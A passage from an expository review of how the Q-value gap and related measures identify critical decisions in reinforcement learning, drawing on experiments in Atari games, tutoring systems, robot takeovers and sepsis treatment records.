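Passing this test doesn't show that the proxy is informative, either. A flat line at the 95th percentile of all the losses would also have about 95 per cent of the test states below it, even though it doesn't depend on the score. The curves rise with the score, especially in Beamrider, and this is the evidence that the score is informative.

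### Warnings before the ship's destruction

A useful safety margin should shrink before something goes wrong. Grushin and colleagues tested this in 100 episodes of Beamrider by computing the margins shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed. They left out Pong because its agents rarely lost points. The table gives the average margins, measured in random actions.

| Agent | Tolerance | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average over all steps |
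|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

Both agents' margins fall before the ship is destroyed, but A3C's falls earlier. Four steps before the destruction, A3C's margin is already well below its average, while APE-X's is still close to its own average and doesn't clearly fall until two steps before. Atari games run at 60 frames a second and agents usually act on every fourth frame, so two steps last less than a fifth of a second.

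The researchers also checked the proxy one step before the ship was destroyed. It was in the top 5 per cent of all scores in 47 per cent of cases for A3C and 22 per cent for APE-X. If the score were unrelated to the danger, both figures would be about 5 per cent. A high score is therefore a warning sign for both agents, but most of each agent's losses happened without one.

Grushin and colleagues conclude from the A3C figure that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent about half of an agent's losses. But nobody took control of the agent in the experiment, so it isn't known how many ships a supervisor would have saved. One step before impact, it may be too late for any action to help, and even when it isn't, the supervisor has to recognise the right action in time. The APE-X figure would support a claim of about a fifth, before allowing for these problems.

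Supervising the top 5 per cent would also produce many calls for help. In an episode with 2,000 decisions, the supervisor would have to attend to 100. If the agent lost one ship in that episode, there would be a 47 per cent chance that one of the 100 calls came just before the loss, so on average fewer than one call in 200 would immediately precede a lost ship. Some of the other calls might come early enough to be more useful, but the published figures don't show how many.

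The results also apply only indirectly to the Q-value gap, because none of these tests used it as the proxy. The 47 per cent came from a range of log-probabilities and the 22 per cent from a range of Q-values. The gap and the range can rank the same moments quite differently when there are many actions. Since the gap estimates the loss from one random action, there is good reason to expect it to predict true criticality better than the range does.

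### The paradox of the bad policy

One step before the ship was destroyed, the table still gave APE-X a margin of two random actions at a tolerance of 1. This seemingly absurd result arises partly because true criticality is defined by comparing random actions with what the agent would have done. If the agent is about to make a fatal mistake, acting at random may do no harm or even help.

The car behind the braking vehicle is the simplest example of the effect. Braking is worth 10, holding speed is worth −10, and a random choice is worth 0. The table gives the results for four policies, with exact Q-values.

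| How often the car brakes | Value under its own policy | True criticality (n = 1) | Q-value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nine times in ten | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Never | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The situation is equally dangerous in every row, and the gap is always 10, but true criticality falls as the driver gets worse. It is negative for the car that never brakes, because a random choice gives that car an even chance of surviving. One random action would be acceptable for this car at any tolerance, however low. A safety margin based on exact true criticality would therefore make the driver that most needs help look the safest.

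This doesn't happen in practice if the score stays high when the policy is wrong. Grushin and colleagues expected it to stay high because an agent learns from many similar situations. If the choice of action mattered in most of them, the agent should still rate its options very differently in the one where it chooses badly. The 47 and 22 per cent figures suggest that the score often does stay high, but in most cases it wasn't among the highest. An agent that detects no danger may rate its actions about the same, so its score could be low.

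The paradox also complicates the comparison between proxy and true criticality. An inspector wants to see a high gap when the agent is about to make a serious mistake, but the density plot shows this as a false positive because the proxy is high and the measured loss is low. Some of the noise in the Atari plots may come from such cases. Grushin and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest looking for a different definition.

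The same simulator could provide a measurement for a single action. The experimenters would reload the saved state, try each action several times, and average the returns for each action separately. These averages estimate the exact Q-values under the agent's own policy. The highest average minus the mean of all the averages is a measured gap, which would be about 10 in every row of the table. This would take more trials, since each action needs its own average, and noise would make the highest average slightly too high. But it would test the Q-value gap against the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

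### Comparing selected decisions with a random selection

It takes less work to check a score by interfering with the decisions it selects, then with the same number chosen at random. If both cause the same loss, the score is no better than random selection. Salla and Stepputtis (2026) ran such a test in *Learning When to Think*, and their results show that comparing equal numbers of decisions isn't always fair.

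Their agent can process each observation for up to eight rounds before it acts, and it learns when to stop. The number of rounds it chooses can serve as a score for how much the decision matters. For each trained agent, they took roughly the quarter of decisions with the most rounds and forced the agent to act after one round instead. They did the same for an equally large random selection of decisions. On the nine tasks where the agent had outperformed a version with a fixed number of rounds, its reward fell by an average of 0.089 with the targeted selection and 0.043 with the random one.

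The comparison favoured the targeted selection, though, because those decisions generally used more rounds of processing to begin with, so cutting them to one round removed more. On PickCube, where a simulated arm picks up a cube, the targeted decisions lost an average of 4.8 rounds each and the random ones 2.5. Salla and Stepputtis therefore added a second control, in which they chose decisions at random until they had removed the same total number of rounds. The table shows how much the reward fell on some of their tasks. In AntMaze a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, in HalfCheetah a robot runs, and in Cube an arm moves two cubes.

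| Task | Reward without interference | Targeted decisions | Same number at random | Same processing removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | 0.493 | 0.106 | 0.039 | 0.084 |
| StackCube | 0.458 | 0.115 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| AntMaze | 0.521 | 0.085 | 0.023 | 0.066 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.935 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Cube | 0.430 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.212 |
| Average of nine tasks | – | 0.089 | 0.043 | 0.078 |

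With the fairer control, the average difference in loss between targeted and random decisions shrinks from 0.046 to 0.012, so most of the score's apparent success came from how much processing the test removed rather than which decisions it chose. Seven of the twelve tasks still show a larger loss from the targeted decisions, and four show practically no difference. In the remaining task, the agent always used one round, so there was nothing to remove.

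This experiment scored states by the processing time the agent chose, not by the Q-value gap, and the agent still chose its actions, only with less preparation. But a similar imbalance could arise in a test of the gap. Large gaps tend to occur in long runs, such as the 20 steps in which a car approaches a slower vehicle. Random actions at those steps would send the car off course for 20 steps in a row, while 20 random actions scattered over an hour's drive would leave it time to recover after each. A fair control would use randomly chosen stretches of the same lengths as those selected by the score.

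Comparing high-scoring decisions with a random selection can't show which important decisions the score missed. To find those, Salla and Stepputtis labelled some decisions as critical using simulator events, such as the gripper touching the cube. In PickCube, 23 per cent of decisions were critical. The agent's top selection contained 35 per cent of all decisions because of tied scores. It included 74 per cent of the critical decisions, about twice as many as a random selection of that size would. About half of the selected decisions were critical.

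These labels reflect the researchers' view of what matters in the task, but a separate measurement gives them some support. Forcing the agent to act after one round lowered the normalised return by only 0.004 while the arm was approaching the cube, but by 0.061 during the grasp and 0.069 while it was steadying the cube or recovering from a slip. The other 26 per cent of critical decisions in PickCube received too little processing to be selected, so a test limited to high scorers would have missed them.

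## Can the gap tell when to advise an agent or take over from it?

Advising an agent takes time and attention, so a supervisor can't correct it at every step and has to choose when interrupting will help most. A large Q-value gap means that a random action would, on average, do much worse than the best one, but the agent may be about to take the best action anyway. The gap's usefulness for timing therefore depends on how much the supervisor also needs to know the agent's next action.

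### Four ways to spend a budget of advice

Torrey and Taylor compared early advising, in which the teacher spends its budget at the start, with importance advising, in which it waits for states with a large Q-value range. The student treats each piece of advice as a lucky experiment: it takes the suggested action and learns from the result. Two further strategies also take account of what the student is about to do:

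- Mistake correcting has the student announce its action first. The teacher steps in only if the range is large enough and it would have acted differently.
- Predictive advising works in the same way, but the teacher predicts the student's action with a model trained on the student's previous episode.

Advice to a student that would otherwise choose at random avoids an immediate loss equal, on average, to the Q-value gap. For any other student, it avoids the policy-weighted loss, which is only 2 for the car that brakes nine times in ten, although the gap is 10. The gap increasingly overstates the value of advice as a student improves. Neither measure includes the later benefit of what the student learns from the advice.

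In Pac-Man, the students trained for 1,000 games with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Torrey and Taylor used two descriptions of the game, one that let agents reach about 3,800 points and one that let them reach about 2,600. They tested six pairings of teacher and student, some with different descriptions or learning methods, and averaged at least 30 training runs for each learning curve.

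Importance advising was only slightly better than early advising, and the difference was significant in four of the six pairings. Mistake correcting differed significantly from importance advising in all six pairings, and Torrey and Taylor report that it was consistently better.

Even the small advantage of importance advising may be overstated. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the most effective one, whereas early advising has no threshold to tune. The best of ten noisy results tends to look better than a typical one. The chosen thresholds also ranged from 20 to 250, so a teacher with a new student wouldn't know in advance which to use.

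Predictive advising did well when the predictions were accurate. In five pairings the teacher predicted 79 to 86 per cent of the student's actions correctly, and in two of those predictive advising was statistically indistinguishable from mistake correcting. In the sixth, accuracy was 61 per cent and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. A wrong prediction can lead the teacher to waste advice on a student that was about to act correctly, or to withhold advice when the student was about to make a mistake.

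The strategies also used up their advice budgets at different speeds. When both agents had the better description of the game, the best version of importance advising spread its advice over 20 games, predictive advising over 60 and mistake correcting over 100. Importance advising gives advice in every important state, including those the student has already mastered.

Relying on stakes alone to decide when to advise can fail when a weaker teacher advises a potentially stronger student. In this pairing, early advising and importance advising made no significant difference compared with no advice. Mistake correcting and predictive advising did help, and the student went on to outperform its teacher.

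In Mountain Car, with a budget of 100, importance advising did significantly better than early advising in all four pairings, though the advantage was again small. This is a little surprising, since no single move in Mountain Car wins or loses an episode. Predictive advising was indistinguishable from early advising in three of the four pairings. Its predictions were right only 44 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three actions.

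So a measure of stakes helps somewhat, but information about the student's likely mistakes helps more. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) had the teacher learn when to advise instead of following a fixed rule. They also found that the quality of a teacher's advice depends partly on how much its performance varies relative to its average.

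### When the learner has to ask for help

Torrey and Taylor's teacher had already mastered the task, so its Q-values were fairly reliable. Often no such teacher exists, and the learner has to decide when to ask a person for help. Early in training, its own Q-values are unreliable. A new Pong agent may rate moving up and moving down about equally just as the ball reaches its paddle, which makes the gap close to zero when the agent most needs advice.

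In *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) therefore had the human expert also assign a criticality level to every state before training starts, usually by marking whole regions where the choice of action matters. The agent then combines these levels with some other rule for requesting advice.

The other rule in their experiment was based on uncertainty. The agent's network produces several separate estimates of the Q-values, and the agent asks for help when the variance between them exceeds 0.04. Karino and colleagues instead used the variance across actions. While the ball is moving away, the estimates may differ on who will win the rally, even though no move the agent makes then would change much. The expert's map is meant to stop the agent from using up advice at such moments.

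Spielberg and Azaria tried two ways of combining the measures. In the first, the agent gets advice only if uncertainty and criticality both pass their thresholds. In the second, the agent multiplies uncertainty by criticality and compares the result with the product of the two thresholds. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.10 and the criticality is 0.4, with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.5. The agent gets no advice under the first rule because the criticality is too low, but it does under the second because the product of the measures, 0.04, exceeds the product of the thresholds, 0.02. The second rule can therefore give a very uncertain agent help in a state that the expert rated as only moderately important.

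Spielberg and Azaria tested both versions in Pong with a budget of 150,000 pieces of advice and five training runs per strategy. Uncertainty-based advice beat no advice. With the first version of criticality-based advice, the agent learned faster early on than with uncertainty alone but did slightly worse later. The multiplied version did much better than the first. In their conclusion, they say both versions outperformed uncertainty-based advice, which overstates the result for the first.

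The early lead fits their argument that a person's knowledge is most useful while the agent's is poor. The later shortfall may be due to the map blocking advice in states where the agent still needed it, which would also explain why the more flexible version did better. But five runs of one game are weak evidence for either explanation. In a longer version of the paper, Spielberg and Azaria report experiments in two environments.

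None of this directly compares the expert's map with the Q-value gap. The rival strategy used the learner's uncertainty about its Q-values, not how much those values differed between actions. A closer test would give two groups of agents the same advice budget, advising one group in regions the map marks as critical and the other in states where the agent's own gap is large.

Someone also has to make the map, and the advice budget doesn't count that work. Making it is easy in Pong, where how critical a state is depends mostly on the ball's distance and direction, but hard in city traffic. Spielberg and Azaria suggested in their earlier work that a person could rate only some of the states and a model could learn to rate the rest.

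### Which of a tutor's decisions affect learning?

Human students are a harder test than software ones. Song Ju and colleagues at North Carolina State University applied the idea to Pyrenees, a web-based tutor that teaches probability to undergraduates. For each problem, the tutor decides whether to show a worked example, let the student solve the problem alone, or share the work with the student. When they share it, the tutor also decides at each step whether to ask for the answer or give it. A policy can make hundreds of these decisions over 12 problems, and it isn't obvious which ones matter.

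Ju first tried to find the critical decisions in 2019 by training two opposing tutoring policies, one to improve learning and one to hinder it, and comparing them. *Pick the Moment* (Ju et al., 2020) instead used Q-values together with short-term rewards. It found, in a simple grid game and in data from the tutor, that a policy could do as well by choosing the best action only at critical decisions as by choosing it every time.

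They then tested a version of this method in a spring 2020 homework assignment, described in *Evaluating Critical Reinforcement Learning Framework in the Field* (2021). The tutor learned its policies from the records of 1,148 earlier students. A decision counted as critical if its Q-value range was above the median for the training data, or if any option was expected to bring an unusually large immediate gain or loss. The only real reward was the improvement between a test before the problems and one after them, so a separate network estimated how much each decision had contributed.

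The tutor's Q-values were neither optimal values nor those of an ordinary policy. They described a tutor that chooses well at critical moments and at random otherwise:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) if s′ is critical

Q(s, a) = r + γ × mean of Q(s′, a′) if s′ is not critical

The difference between the two lines is γ times the Q-value gap in s′. So although the range is used to identify critical states, the gap measures how much value is lost by treating one as unimportant. When the tutor chooses among three types of problem, some decisions could be above the median by one measure and below it by the other.

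Of the 164 students assigned to three groups, 129 finished. Ju and colleagues left out 14 of them, eight for scoring perfectly on the first test and six for working together.

| Group | Critical decisions | Other decisions | Students analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decisions done well | Best action | Random action | 37 |
| Critical decisions done badly | Worst action | Random action | 39 |
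| Full policy | Best action | Best action | 39 |

Students learned significantly more when the tutor handled the critical decisions well than when it handled them badly, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.031 on the full final test and 0.025 on the part that matched the first test). The group whose tutor acted randomly at other moments scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the full test than the group with the full policy, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.217).

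A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two policies are equally good. Based on the group sizes, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.16 standard deviations in favour of the full policy to 0.74 in favour of the partly random one. The full policy is therefore unlikely to have a large advantage, but it may have a small one. The partly random policy's slight lead is due either to chance or to errors in the Q-values, because if the values were exact, random choices could never beat the best action on average.

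It is less clear that the method found the right decisions. The median rule alone labels half the decisions in the training data critical, and taking the worst action at any half of the decisions might harm learning. Ju and colleagues had no group in which the tutor chose the worst action at decisions labeled non-critical, or at a random half of all decisions. Such a group would show whether the critical decisions mattered more.

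Students whose tutor handled the critical decisions badly also saw many more worked examples and spent less time on training. The other group may have learned more simply because it solved more problems. A tutor that always showed fewer worked examples might have achieved the same benefit without identifying any critical decisions.

*Student-Tutor Mixed-Initiative Decision-making Supported by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ju, Yang and colleagues, reports the team's autumn 2020 test of an approach closer to mistake correcting. Students chose the type of each problem. The tutor overruled them only if the decision was critical and they had picked an option it rated worse, and it then explained why. A comparison group had no choice and followed a policy designed by an instructor with more than 20 years' experience.

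The analysis covered 58 students who could choose and 47 who followed the instructor's policy. Ju and colleagues report significantly higher learning gains for the first group. The final scores were close, 0.81 against 0.78 out of 1 (p = 0.411), but the students who could choose had started slightly lower. The advantage came from students with high initial scores, since the two approaches worked equally well for those with low initial scores.

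This result is encouraging for a tutor that leaves students alone most of the time. However, the two groups differed in when the tutor stepped in, who made the decisions, which policy guided the tutor and whether it gave explanations. Testing the effect of timing alone would require a group in which the same tutor overruled an equal number of poor choices, picked at random.

### When people actually take over from a robot

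In all these experiments, a program decided when to step in or ask. The people in the 2018 studies only said when they would take control. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did when they could take over at any moment. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three object-handling tasks. They watched it from two camera angles and could steer it with a 3D mouse. The 24 sessions produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

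To judge the robot's decisions, the researchers trained a separate reference agent for each task and treated its Q-values as approximately optimal. They divided the Q-value of the robot's action by that of the best action. A ratio of 1 means the robot chose the best action, and a lower ratio means it made a mistake. If people react to mistakes as they happen, the ratio should be lower when they take over, but it was nearly identical in states with and without intervention.

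Progress did separate the two. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured it as the change in the value of the state over the last k steps:

progress = V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

All eight participants tended to take over after this value had stopped rising or begun to fall.

The researchers also tried to predict takeovers in held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

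| Rule for predicting a takeover | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the rate people intervened | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

By these figures, the progress rule flags about 29 per cent of moments and the poor-action rule about 33 per cent, so the progress rule catches more takeovers with fewer alarms, though more than four in five of those alarms are false. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose the progress rule's window length and progress threshold by searching for the best combination of precision and recall on human data. They describe both the tuning data and the test data as held out, so it is unclear whether the two were separate. If they overlapped, the rule's advantage would be somewhat inflated.

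The result does not directly test the Q-value gap, because the ratio depends on which action the robot takes. A robot that is correctly lowering a peg into a hole may have a ratio of 1 but a large gap, because the task is delicate. Testing the gap would require calculating it at each takeover and comparing it with the gap at other moments.

But the finding does expose a weakness that the gap shares with the ratio. When both use optimal values, a brief mistake loses almost no value if it is easy to undo. Suppose a robot is 50 steps from its goal, which earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. If it hovers in place for one step, its action is worth 99 per cent as much as the best one. The ratio stays at 0.99 for as long as the robot hovers, so no single step looks alarming. After ten steps, a competent robot would have raised the value of its state from 0.605 to 0.669, while the hovering robot's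 would still be 0.605. Measuring progress over several steps adds up the small losses that a score for a single state treats separately.

The robot's own values could be more informative, because they should be low if it is likely to keep hovering. But the gap might still be small, because one random movement would rarely get the robot unstuck. A stalled robot can therefore badly need help in a state where no single action matters much.

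### Do people choose their moments badly?

People often chose poor actions after taking over from the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long the robot would take to finish after each human action, compared with the best action. On average, it would take 3.16 times as long when people were correcting the robot and 1.91 times as long when they were demonstrating the full task. About 30 per cent of the stretches under human control moved the robot further from its goal. By the reference agent's estimate, the human action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

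That estimate may be unfair to people. There can be several good ways to grasp an object, and the reference agent may undervalue those it rarely used. The 3D mouse was also a clumsy tool. And a poor correction doesn't prove that the moment was badly chosen, since a person can notice a real problem and then correct it badly.

People may also have had good reasons to wait. One odd movement is weak evidence of trouble when a robot is still learning, and the robot may recover without help. A stall over many steps is stronger evidence, and waiting does little harm in tasks like these. People need time to react, too, and Teegavarapu and colleagues note earlier evidence that human feedback can lag behind what an agent does.

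The set-up may have encouraged this behaviour. The researchers write that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions told them to do so, the link with stalled progress comes partly from the instructions. Participants could also step in as often as they liked, so the study doesn't show when they would intervene if they could do so only a few times.

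To prove that people take over at the wrong time, experimenters would need to know what would have happened otherwise. They could reload the simulator at the moment of each takeover, let the robot continue alone, and compare the result with what the person achieved. Repeating this a few steps earlier and later would show whether another moment would have been better. On the present evidence, people's corrections are often poor, and scores for single states miss much of what prompts people to intervene, but it is not yet known whether the timing is also poor.

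The difference matters to anyone who develops training methods with simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise robots trained by six methods on two tasks, then ranked the methods by final success. A simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking, but one that reacted to poor actions produced a different ranking and favoured a method that imitates the corrections. The study compared just six methods, but the result is a reason for caution about advice strategies that researchers have tested only on software.

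Waiting for the agent to stall is a sensible rule for a robot that hovers over a can, because the supervisor loses only a few seconds. The rule fails on the highway, where a car makes excellent progress until the vehicle in front brakes. The gap would rise as soon as that vehicle began braking, early enough to help somewhat, but it would rise just as much if the car was about to brake without help.

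## Which decisions does the gap misjudge even when the values are exact?

Even with exact optimal Q-values in every state, the gap can be a poor guide to where a trained agent loses return. It measures the average loss from choosing an action uniformly at random, and trained agents rarely choose that way.

### Stakes and the chance of error

The policy-weighted loss replaces the random choice with the choices the policy actually makes:

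L(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [max of Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a)]

The formula weights each action's shortfall from the best one by how often the policy takes that action. With equal weights of 1/n, it gives the Q-value gap.

Two invented states, with two actions each, show how far apart the two measures can be.

| | Loss from the wrong action | Chance that the agent takes it | Q-value gap | Policy-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
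| First state | 100 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Second state | 10 | 0.3 | 5 | 3 |

The gap is ten times as large in the first state, but the agent loses 30 times as much per visit in the second. The gap measures how much is at stake, but not how likely the agent is to get the decision wrong. An inspector who can check only one state and wants to raise the agent's average return should pick the second.

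The range and the variance of the Q-values also rank the first state as the most critical, because neither uses the policy's probabilities. Policy entropy uses them but gives the same order, because low entropy counts as critical and the agent's preference is much stronger in the first state.

### How the losses add up

The policy-weighted loss has another useful property: added up over an agent's run, it gives the agent's entire shortfall. This follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies. If one of them is optimal and the other is the policy π under test, the lemma becomes

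V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = expected value of Σ γ^t × L(s_t)

where the agent starts in s₀, follows π, and is in state s_t at step t.

The proof takes a few lines. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state, so the expected loss at step t is the expected value of

V*(s_t) − r_t − γ × V*(s_{t+1})

If we multiply each step's terms by γ^t and add them up, the value subtracted at one step cancels the value added at the next. Only V*(s₀) and the agent's discounted rewards remain, and those rewards add up to its return. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the proof in this form. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) uses an undiscounted version to measure how far a learner falls short of an expert it imitates.

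As a check, suppose the car from the first worked example stays in its lane on the open road and then never brakes. With optimal values, both lanes are worth 9, so staying loses nothing. Holding speed behind the braking vehicle loses 20, or 18 after one step of discounting. This matches the difference between an optimal driver's return of 9 and the car's return of −9.

The sum counts a state each time the agent visits it. If the agent visits the first invented state 40 times in an episode and the second only once, it loses a total return of 4 in the first and 3 in the second, ignoring discounting. The first state is then the better one to fix after all, but only because the agent visits it more often, which the gap doesn't take into account.

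Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives the same total but can assign it to different decisions. The calculation then uses the advantages under the car's own policy, in the states an optimal driver would visit. If that driver changes lanes, the car's entire loss of 18 is assigned to its choice of lane instead of its failure to brake.

### When nobody knows how often the agent errs

An agent with exact optimal Q-values could always take the highest-valued action. Its policy-weighted loss would then be zero in every state, so it would not single out any state for inspection. Any mistakes would have to come from outside the policy, such as from a faulty sensor, a slipping wheel or a passenger who grabs the steering wheel, and the policy's probabilities don't include those.

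Suppose that a fault replaces the agent's action with a uniformly random one with probability q. The expected loss in a state becomes

(1 − q) × L(s) + q × G(s)

For a policy that is otherwise perfect, the expected loss is q × G(s). If q is the same in every state, the gap ranks states exactly by expected loss, even if q is unknown.

Stakes also matter when the mistakes are the policy's own, because a low error rate is hard to establish. Suppose an inspector watches the agent pass through the first invented state 100 times without an error. At 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only error rates above about 3 per cent. An error rate of 3 per cent would give an expected loss of 3, the same as in the second state. It would take about 3,000 visits without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. Until then, there is good reason to keep the first state on the list.

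This defence weakens as evidence about errors accumulates. Error rates are seldom equal across states, since agents tend to do worse in situations they rarely met in training. A list based on stakes alone therefore includes many decisions the agent handles well. In Torrey and Taylor's advice experiments, a teacher used its advice budget better when it had access to the student's next action as well as the stakes. One compromise is to multiply the stakes by the highest error rate that testing hasn't yet ruled out. The first state would then start near the top of the list and move down as the agent kept choosing correctly there.

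### Danger that builds up over several steps

Suppose a robot is on a narrow path, with a hut ten steps ahead and a cliff behind. Four steps back would take it over the edge. At each time step, the robot can move one step towards the hut or one step towards the cliff. Each time step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives a further −100, and rewards are not discounted.

| Wrong steps so far | Q-value of stepping towards the hut | Q-value of stepping towards the cliff | Q-value gap |
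|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | −11 | −13 | 1 |
| 2 | −12 | −14 | 1 |
| 3 | −13 | −101 | 44 |

A wrong step normally lowers the return by 2, one for the step itself and one for the step back, so the gap is 1. It stays at 1 until the robot is at the edge, because optimal values are calculated as if the robot turns round straight after any mistake. But if the next four steps are random, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them go the wrong way. The expected loss from those four steps is about 9.4, more than twice the sum of four separate one-step losses.

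By the performance difference lemma, the losses at each step still add up to the total shortfall in return. A robot that walks straight over the edge loses 2, 2, 2 and then 88, so its return is 94 below the best possible. But almost all of that loss comes at the last step, so a supervisor who waits for a large gap has only one step to act.

Small gaps can add up to a huge loss even without a cliff. Kakade and Langford describe a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. The best route across a row of 50 states takes 49 steps, but an agent that acts at random needs more than 10^15 on average. They use the example to show how slowly an agent can learn by random exploration, but it also shows that the gap can understate what is at stake. If each step gives a reward of -1, the gap is at most 4/3 in every state.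 The total loss is enormous because the random agent keeps returning to states it has already left.

The natural fix is to randomize several actions in a row, as Grushin and colleagues do when they measure true criticality. The number of actions has to be chosen carefully, though. On the path, the expected loss is 9.4 for four random steps but only 3 for three, because three steps can't reach the edge. This method also needs a simulator and far more computation than a single subtraction.

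Random errors are also a poor model of a persistent fault. If the cliff were 20 steps away, 20 random steps would all go the wrong way about once in a million attempts, whereas a robot with a reversed compass would walk over the edge every time. Repeating one action many times in the simulator would expose this danger and takes little computation, only one run per action if the environment is deterministic. This test would miss disasters that require a particular sequence of different mistakes.

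### Dead ends

The gap is zero in a dead end, a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does. One example is the moment just before an unavoidable crash in Huang and colleagues' simulator. The gap is also zero on an empty road, where all the actions are equally good.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues looked for dead ends in the intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Under this reward, the optimal Q-value of a treatment is minus the lowest probability of death that doctors can still achieve after giving it. Fatemi and colleagues proved that a state is a dead end exactly when every treatment has a value of −1.

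An easy fix is to show the state's value beside the gap. The gap is zero both in a dead end and in a state from which doctors can certainly save the patient, but the value is −1 in the first and 0 in the second. This takes no extra computation if the values are already known, but the state's value is harder to interpret with an ordinary reward, because a low value may mean only that there is little left to gain.

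The gap is more useful one step before a dead end. Suppose three treatments have values of −0.2, −1 and −1. The gap is 0.53, and it drops to zero once someone gives one of the two fatal treatments. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the states next to dead ends may be the most important to flag, because they may offer the last chance to prevent failure. In their test maze, an agent that enters a dead end may wander for a random number of steps before it fails. An investigator can work back from the failure, through the zeros, to the last large gap and find the decision that made failure inevitable.

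Fatemi and colleagues used values that neural networks learned from patient records to estimate that 12 per cent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some of them as early as 24 hours before death. Because these cases are in the past, nobody can check the estimates by giving the same patients other treatments.

A gap of zero in a dead end can mislead a supervisor watching in real time if she can do something the agent can't, which is often the case. *When to Ask for Help*, by Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off the table. The arm can't get it back, but a person can pick it up, so the paper gives the agent an extra action, asking for a reset. If four arm movements are each worth 0 in the stuck state, the gap is 0 because the list of actions leaves out the only one that would help. Adding a reset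 worth 8 to the list raises the gap to 6.4.

Xie and colleagues also change the reward so that the agent learns to avoid getting stuck. Once the agent enters a state it can't return from, it receives slightly less than the worst ordinary reward at every step from then on. If the worst ordinary reward is 0, the penalty is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, being stuck is worth −10. Suppose that four of five movements are worth 5 and the fifth, which pushes the object off the table, was worth 0 before the penalty. The penalty raises the gap from 1 to 3. With or without the penalty, the gap is zero once the object is on the floor.

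A person has to identify the irreversible states but doesn't have to check every state. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the first irreversible state in a run of 10,000 steps with about 14 questions. On the harder object-handling tasks, Xie and colleagues' agents needed only around 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training.

A separate risk estimate can also raise false alarms if it is based on the wrong future behaviour. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023), an earlier method mistakes some safe states for dead ends because it estimates risk under the agent's ordinary policy, and the agent has explored those states too little. The paper instead estimates risk under the safest possible behaviour, so the risk is zero wherever a safe way out exists. This avoids the false alarms, but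 an agent that doesn't know the safe way out may still fail in a state whose estimated risk is zero.

### Harms missing from the reward

Q-values add up rewards, so they can't reflect a harm that the reward leaves out. In the driving study, Huang and colleagues rewarded the car for moving forward and penalised it for getting close to other cars, leaving the centre of its lane, turning and steering sharply. The reward had no term for cyclists, and a highway simulator doesn't need one. If a designer used the same reward on a country road, passing a cyclist with two metres to spare could have the same Q-value as passing with 20 centimetres, which would make the gap zero.

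Better calculations wouldn't help, because these measures all use the same reward. The policy-weighted loss would also be zero, as would the measured loss from randomizing those two choices for one step or for 20. An optimal agent might pass too close every time without raising any of these scores.

A designer can fix this by learning a second set of values for the harm alone and computing a separate gap from them, equal to the average expected harm over all actions minus the lowest. If the wide pass has a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist and the close one has a 5 per cent chance, this gap is 2.45 percentage points. Fatemi and colleagues use risk values of this kind to limit dangerous choices. Under their rule, if a treatment has at least an 80 per cent chance of leading to death or a dead end, the policy should choose it at most 20 per cent of the time.

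Someone still has to specify the harm and find data that records it. Fatemi and colleagues count only deaths, so a treatment that saves a patient but permanently damages her kidneys would score the same as one that saves her without lasting damage. A second gap also needs its own threshold. Merging the two scores into one would avoid that, but would require choosing how much weight to give the harm, which the original reward did not specify.

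When nobody has thought to name a harm, the best available check is for a person to notice what is missing from the agent's critical states, such as any state that includes a cyclist. The Pong study gives little reason to rely on people noticing such omissions.

### Rare disasters

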